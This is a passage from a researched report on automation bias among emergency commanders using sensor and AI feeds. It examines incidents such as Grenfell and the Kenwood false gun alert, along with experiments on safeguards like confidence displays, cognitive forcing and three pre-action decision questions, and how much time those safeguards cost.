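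TEPCO's reconstruction is good evidence that the gauge was wrong, but it cannot show how much the error changed the outcome. The workers had no normal power, and a correct reading would not have given them a working pump, though it might have made them look for one more urgently.

### When the picture never arrives

At Grenfell Tower, the fire commanders lacked a feed that could have corrected a mistaken belief. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the London tower block's cladding and reached the top of the building within 20 minutes, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2019). Residents initially received the standard advice to stay in their flats, which assumes that walls, floors and doors will confine a fire to the flat where it starts (compartmentation). At Grenfell, the fire travelled up the outside and came in through the windows.

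Thompson (2019), in *NPAS helicopter encryption error 'contributed' to Grenfell deaths*, describes the inquiry's findings about the National Police Air Service helicopters. The first arrived just before 1:50 and could transmit live video. But the helicopters used a police encryption channel by default, and the London Fire Brigade did not have the key. The crews did not realise this because nobody had trained them in the difference between the two encryption systems. The brigade could not see any of the footage until after 10:00.

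The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's stills from the footage show some of what the commanders missed. By 2:23 the fire had moved from the east face of the tower onto the south face, and flames were also visible at the top of the north face. By 2:32 they had spread further across the north face. The commanders appear to have believed that the fire was confined to the outside of the building. The inquiry concluded that an aerial view of all four sides would have been "extremely valuable" and might have helped them realise that fire had entered many flats. Their failure to realise this contributed to the delay in telling residents to leave.

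It is uncertain how many lives the video could have saved. The inquiry concluded that commanders should have ordered an evacuation between 1:30 and 1:50, but they did not formally abandon the "stay put" advice until 2:47. The first helicopter arrived only at the end of that window, so even a perfect video link could hardly have helped commanders order the evacuation in time, though it could have shortened the delay that followed. When the helicopter arrived, 168 of the 297 occupants had escaped, and another 59 got out later.

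Video might not have changed the commanders' minds immediately either. It would have shown flames spreading around the outside, and an officer who trusted the building's compartmentation could have taken that for a severe cladding fire. Other evidence was already available. Trapped residents were telling emergency call-takers about smoke and fire in their flats. The inquiry criticised the brigade for wider failings, including poor preparation for a fire in which "stay put" no longer worked.

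Grenfell is still a serious objection to simply advising commanders to distrust feeds. The commanders there relied for too long on an assumption about the building, and a feed was one of the few things that could have tested it. A service that responds to Uruzgan or Kenwood by giving its commanders less video could make this kind of mistake more likely.

### How far over-reliance explains these cases

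None of the investigators mainly blamed excessive trust in a machine. They more often found that people had failed to pass on information, had misinterpreted it or had lacked the equipment to obtain it. Kenwood is the only case in which artificial intelligence made the original error, and people corrected it almost at once.

Over-reliance may still have been present. Investigators look for faults that can be fixed, so they tend to write about training, procedures and equipment. Where they find that a command post "failed to provide analysis", a psychologist might say that its staff accepted a picture without checking it. Given the time available and the stakes, Uruzgan is the clearest case of too little verification. Kenwood is a doubtful case, and the Surprise team checked a great deal but had no check that could settle the question.

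Extreme time pressure was not the common factor either. People in the experiments usually had seconds to decide, while the people in these cases had between 13 minutes and several hours, enough time to ask another person a question. They may still have felt hurried, which is harder for investigators to establish than how much time they had. Thirteen minutes would not feel long to a principal who believes there is a gun outside the school, and the fire at Grenfell kept growing while the commanders were making decisions.

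The cases also suggest a communication problem that the laboratory studies largely leave out, since most experiments put one person in front of one screen. In all three cases, somebody had information that could have prevented or limited the harm, but it did not reach the person making the decision. At Kenwood the reviewers had cancelled the alert, in Uruzgan the drone crew had seen two children, and at Grenfell the helicopter was filming the tower. Training one officer to be more sceptical would have helped only if it had led that officer to ask the right person.

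### What cases can prove

At Kenwood, a false alert brought armed police to a school despite prompt and correct human review. In Surprise, a trained team took repeated readings and still missed the main danger. These cases show that such failures are possible, but five cases cannot show how often they happen or whether commanders generally check too little.

The main difficulty is that investigators study emergencies that ended badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders use a sensor feed 10,000 times and it is wrong 200 times. They check it half the time, whether it is right or wrong, and a check reveals 80% of the errors. They will catch 80 errors and miss 120, 100 because they did not check and 20 because the check did not reveal the error. If one missed error in 20 leads to an investigation, there will be about six investigations, and about five will find that the commander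 did not check, even though commanders check half the time.

Those six reports could not establish that commanders should check more, although someone who read them would probably conclude this and might be right. The reports would leave out the 4,900 times that commanders skipped the check and the feed was correct, the 80 errors that checks caught, and the harm caused by the delay of checking. If each of the 5,000 checks did one unit of harm through delay, checking was worthwhile only if the errors it caught would have done more than 62.5 units of harm each, on average.

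Harm from delay is hard to find in the records. If a commander waits two minutes for confirmation and a casualty dies, an investigator may attribute the death to the fire. Under-reliance on sound information is therefore probably even harder to detect than over-reliance. Grenfell is unusual because the footage the commanders had not seen survived, so the inquiry could compare what they believed with what it showed.

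Some over-reliance also goes uninvestigated, because a person the software missed may never be found. Drone programmes in fire services are new, so few fatal incidents involving a drone feed have been fully investigated.

Hindsight distorts judgments of the cases that investigators do examine. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more predictable than people who don't know. After the search at Kenwood, officers viewed the alert image and thought the object looked more like a bag, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. By then they had found no gun, so their opinion is poor evidence of what a careful person would have seen beforehand. The reviewers' decision is much better evidence, because they cancelled the alert before they knew whether there was a gun.

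The same test helps with the other cases. In Uruzgan, the drone crew spotted the two children before the attack, so that warning is not a product of hindsight. At Surprise, the end of the white cloud looks like a warning in hindsight, but a team that had watched gas pour out for more than an hour could easily have taken it as a sign of improvement.

Successful reliance on machines receives much less scrutiny. After California's cameras detected the Auburn fire early, nobody needed to investigate whether the dispatchers had checked the alert enough. After the Kenwood incident, county councilman Julian Jones said the school system and police had shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes. The joint statement that quotes Jones gives no details of those examples, while the false alert has an official timeline accurate to the minute.

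## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance, and what they cost in time

By 2001, psychologists had tested three obvious safeguards against over-reliance on machines, with mostly disappointing results: giving people a partner, warning them about the problem and reminding them to check. Some other safeguards have worked better, though rarely in tests with incident commanders. Each requires extra seconds at the incident, an extra member of staff or training time beforehand.

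### Partners, warnings and reminders

Skitka tested all three with 144 students in a flight simulation. An earlier group using the same simulation had followed 65% of an aid's wrong directions. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map, and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

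The instructions also differed between groups. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directions, and another that they must. A third group was also told that they must verify, and received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every direction.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions for another six. Pairs did no better than individuals, and neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference. Students who received the explanation followed fewer of the six wrong directions, an average of 2.59, compared with 3.31 for those who were only ordered to verify and 3.84 for those who were told they could verify. The explanation did not help students notice the events that the aid missed. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka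 and colleagues, 2000) reports the same pattern.

Across the whole experiment, students missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the failure of the pairs is surprising. The partners' lapses were probably not independent, since they shared one screen and one aid. The second student also had sums to do, and each may have left some of the watching to the other.

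The explanation may have worked only for wrong directions because people can check a direction, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives none. A similar briefing might lead a commander to question a casualty marked on a map, but not a yard where none is marked.

Professional aircrews did not show even that limited benefit. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, found no effect from training about automation bias or from display prompts, and crews were as prone to the bias as pilots flying alone. Crews also still falsely remembered signs of an engine fire. A short briefing takes no time at the incident and may still be worth giving, but a fire service shouldn't count on it, or on a second officer looking at the same tablet.

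### Showing how sure the machine is

McGuirl and Sarter had more success with a display that showed an aid's confidence in each case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continuous updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely.

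A confidence figure takes only a glance to read, but Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from such figures in an experiment with 56 students. The students had to steer a simulated ship clear of another one. An aid recommended a turn, and they then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. The half who saw the aid's confidence in its recommendation followed 61% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

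The aid's confidence figures may have been part of the problem. When it showed a confidence of 75 to 80%, its recommendation to turn was always right. At 70 to 74% it was right 73% of the time, and at 65 to 69% it was right 59% of the time. A student who took these figures literally would have trusted the best advice too little and also relied too much on the worst. The displayed range was also narrow, so the weakest advice did not look much weaker than the strongest.

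*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from confidence figures. In its task, people chose uncrewed vehicles with the help of an adviser that was right 75% of the time. The instructor pilots had an advantage over both groups because the aircraft's behaviour soon gave them evidence of whether their response was working. A commander who moves a search crew away from an apparently empty yard may get no such evidence.

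A service should check confidence figures against results before showing them on a commander's screen. About nine in ten detections marked 90% should turn out to be real.

### Explaining how the machine works

Pharmer and colleagues' other experiment suggests that explaining an aid beforehand may help more. In an earlier study, the ship aid based its advice only on safety and efficiency. The new version also used the rule that a ship should turn right and pass behind the other vessel, and 72 students learned this before they started. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, against the rule, the students complied 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

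On these figures, the students made better use of both good and bad advice. But both the aid and the explanation had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The paper's introduction also gives 63% as the earlier rate of compliance with left-turn advice. If that is the comparable figure, compliance with good advice did not improve.

Explanations shown during the task have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. In the uncrewed vehicle task, people used the adviser more accurately when they could see how it had made its calculations. An enlarged picture of the warm shape that triggered an alert could make checking easy enough for a commander, while three sentences about the software's reasoning probably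 would not.

A display is probably also safer if it describes what the sensor detected instead of telling the commander what to do. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions of the ice. A description such as "warm shape, rear bedroom" takes no longer to read than the command "search rear bedroom".

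### Making people judge first

Designers can also make people think before they accept a system's answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. The system might hide its answer until the user has given their own, or ask the user why the answer could be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" serve the same purpose.

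*AI Watchdog* concludes that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed, particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. The versions that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate users, and too much interruption adds to mental workload, which is a problem for a commander who already has radio calls waiting.

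A recent test shows both the benefit and a less obvious drawback. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its answer either at once or only after the participant had answered differently. The table gives the results as errors per 1,000 decisions.

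| Type of error | AI's answer shown at once | Participant answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | 56 | 40 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less likely to accept it when it was wrong or reject it when it was right. But when a participant and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted the participant to reconsider. As a result, 28 of the AI's 75 errors went uncorrected when people answered first, compared with 21 when they saw its answer immediately. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

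In two further experiments, people saw the AI's answer, or a score for how similar the faces were, only if they asked for it. Neither option improved overall accuracy. People asked for the AI's answer in about 27% of cases, and they then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to recognise a wrong answer.

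A commander travelling to a fire could use the same idea by telling the crew what they expect to find before opening the drone video. This takes about five seconds. The earlier baggage experiments also give some support for looking first. But a commander who expects an empty yard and then sees one on the screen still needs to ask what the camera could not show.

### Three questions before acting

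The best evidence from real commanders concerns a different kind of prompt. Cohen-Hatton and Honey, whose helmet-camera study had found that commanders often go straight from assessment to action, gave some commanders about an hour of training in three questions, as they describe in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*:

- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

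The commanders practised on paused footage of a car trapped in floodwater, referring to the questions as they explained what they would do next. A comparison group watched the same footage and followed standard guidance. In the first experiment, 48 commanders from 11 UK fire services took charge of a house fire, a road collision and a skip fire in virtual reality, though two dropped out with motion sickness. Smaller groups then faced the same three incidents on a training ground, or only the house fire, in a building the researchers had set alight.

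In virtual reality, commanders with the new training were more likely to form an explicit plan after assessing the situation than to act immediately. In the other two settings, the training removed the usual preference for immediate action but did not clearly replace it with a preference for planning first. The table shows how often commanders anticipated what might happen next and how quickly they responded to unexpected events.

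| Setting | Commanders | Anticipations, standard training | Anticipations, new training | Response, standard training | Response, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 5.7 s | 4.5 s |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Live house fire | 24 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |

The increase in anticipation was statistically significant in virtual reality and at the live fire. None of the differences in response time was significant, so the researchers found no general slowing. But with 12 commanders in each group at the live fire, the figures are compatible with anything from a slight gain in speed to a delay of about 2.6 seconds. Few people would object to a delay of that size before an order to enter a building.

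Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not test reliance on machines, nor did they measure whether the decisions were better or whether crews understood the plans more clearly. The commanders faced the incidents soon after training, so the experiments can't show how long the habit lasts.

UK national guidance now includes the three questions as "decision controls". NFCC's *Decision-making* describes them as a rapid mental check that commanders should make before acting wherever feasible, or as soon as possible afterwards. The check applies even when a cue has prompted an immediate, intuitive decision. NFCC also advises commanders to question areas of uncertainty, especially where they have made assumptions.

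The second question could expose a bad feed, because NFCC asks commanders to consider which cues they expect to follow from an action. Suppose a map marks a casualty in a back bedroom, and the commander sends in a crew, expecting them to report finding someone within two minutes. If the crew reports an empty room, the commander has a reason to doubt the map's other marks too. But none of the three questions asks where the information came from. A service could add a fourth, such as "Who or what has confirmed this?", though its effect would need testing.

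### Practices at the command post

The case for most other safeguards rests on reasoning from related experiments, not on trials with incident commanders.

A service can name one person to interpret the feed and report its limits, which might add five seconds to a radio message. Skitka's results with pairs suggest that an interpreter who has other work to do and looks at the same screen as everyone else may add little. The interpreter needs few other duties and a way to ask crews what they can see for themselves.

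The main cost is staff. Filling one post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, before allowing for leave or sickness. A service that already sends a camera operator with its drone could give that person the job, while a small rural service might have to take a firefighter from a crew.

Displays could also show the age of each image and shade the ground the camera has not covered. This would help commanders remember the hidden part of a search area. Both features take only a glance to read, but they help only if people notice them. Students and pilots showed no benefit from seeing the word "Verify", so a small time stamp that is always on the screen may also go unnoticed.

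Before an order that is hard to reverse, such as ending a search, a service could require confirmation from a second source that doesn't depend on the same camera. The check might take 20 seconds if a crew is already in the right place and several minutes if someone has to walk there. Ordering the students to verify did not change their behaviour, so a written policy probably won't be enough. Making one officer responsible for radioing the crew and recording its answer may work better. In an earlier experiment, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy, which gives this some indirect support.

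At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes, but the principal had already received it. If the alert had gone only to the reviewers at first, the principal would have had nothing to report. With a real gun, though, this safeguard would delay the warning to everyone else by up to two minutes, unless the reviewers worked faster.

Exercises with planted faults have better experimental support, from the Berlin studies of training with a faulty aid. That training helped mainly with the kind of error students had encountered, so a fire service would need to plant missed casualties, false detections, frozen video and misplaced symbols. Exercises take training time but add no delay at an incident.

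Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service* similarly suggests inserting two or three obvious errors into AI-written reports to see whether staff notice. Its author, Kevin Sofen, who spent 14 years at the equipment company W.S. Darley, knows a software developer who does this and finds that most users miss the errors. This is an anecdote about paperwork, and sensor faults are often less obvious than errors in a report.

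Planting faults in training exercises could also teach commanders to distrust a reliable system. If a third of exercises include a fault but the real feed is wrong in 2% of cases, commanders may expect far more errors than the feed makes. Instructors should tell them the real error rate afterwards, if it is known.

### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards, given how little the briefings achieved with students and pilots.

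The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, or that dispatches or prioritises police, fire and medical responders. Software that marks people in a drone's video for a commander already at the scene does not clearly count as high-risk, although some police uses, such as remote facial recognition, do under other headings. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027, so services need to confirm which date now applies.

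American fire-service advice from 2026 is more general. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* recommends that departments use a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, to evaluate, deploy and govern AI tools. In FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator*, Dan Chuparkoff urges fire service leaders to use AI for routine work and to keep judgment, accountability and decisions human. Keeping decisions human is sensible, but it doesn't prevent over-reliance. In the experiments on automation bias, people usually made the final decision themselves, and many still accepted the machine's mistakes.

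### When the feed is right

A fire chief could reasonably object that extra checks will lead to deaths. If a feed is right 98% of the time, 49 out of every 50 checks delay a correct order. People also under-rely on good machines, as the clinicians did when they kept most of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice. A safeguard that makes commanders more suspicious could worsen this under-reliance.

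The objection is a strong argument against checking everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders give 1,000 orders based on a feed, and the feed is wrong for 2% of them. 900 of the orders are easy to reverse, and an error in one of these does 10 units of harm. The other 100 are hard to reverse, and an error does 100 units. A check finds 80% of errors in time to prevent the harm, but the delay from each check does 1 unit of harm.

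Checking only the 100 orders that are hard to reverse catches far fewer errors than checking every order, but it does more good than harm. The checks prevent 160 units of harm and the delays cause 100. If commanders check every order, the checks prevent 304 units and the delays cause 1,000.

Even the second policy needs an exception when delay is unusually dangerous, such as when fire is about to cut off the stairs. A service could have the commander ask for a second source and act if no answer comes within 30 seconds.

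The numbers in this example are invented because services seldom know how long their checks take or how often the checks change a decision. They could find out in exercises by recording when a commander asks for confirmation, when the answer arrives and whether the crew was ready to move before then. A check that always finishes while the crew is still preparing adds almost no delay, even when the feed is right.
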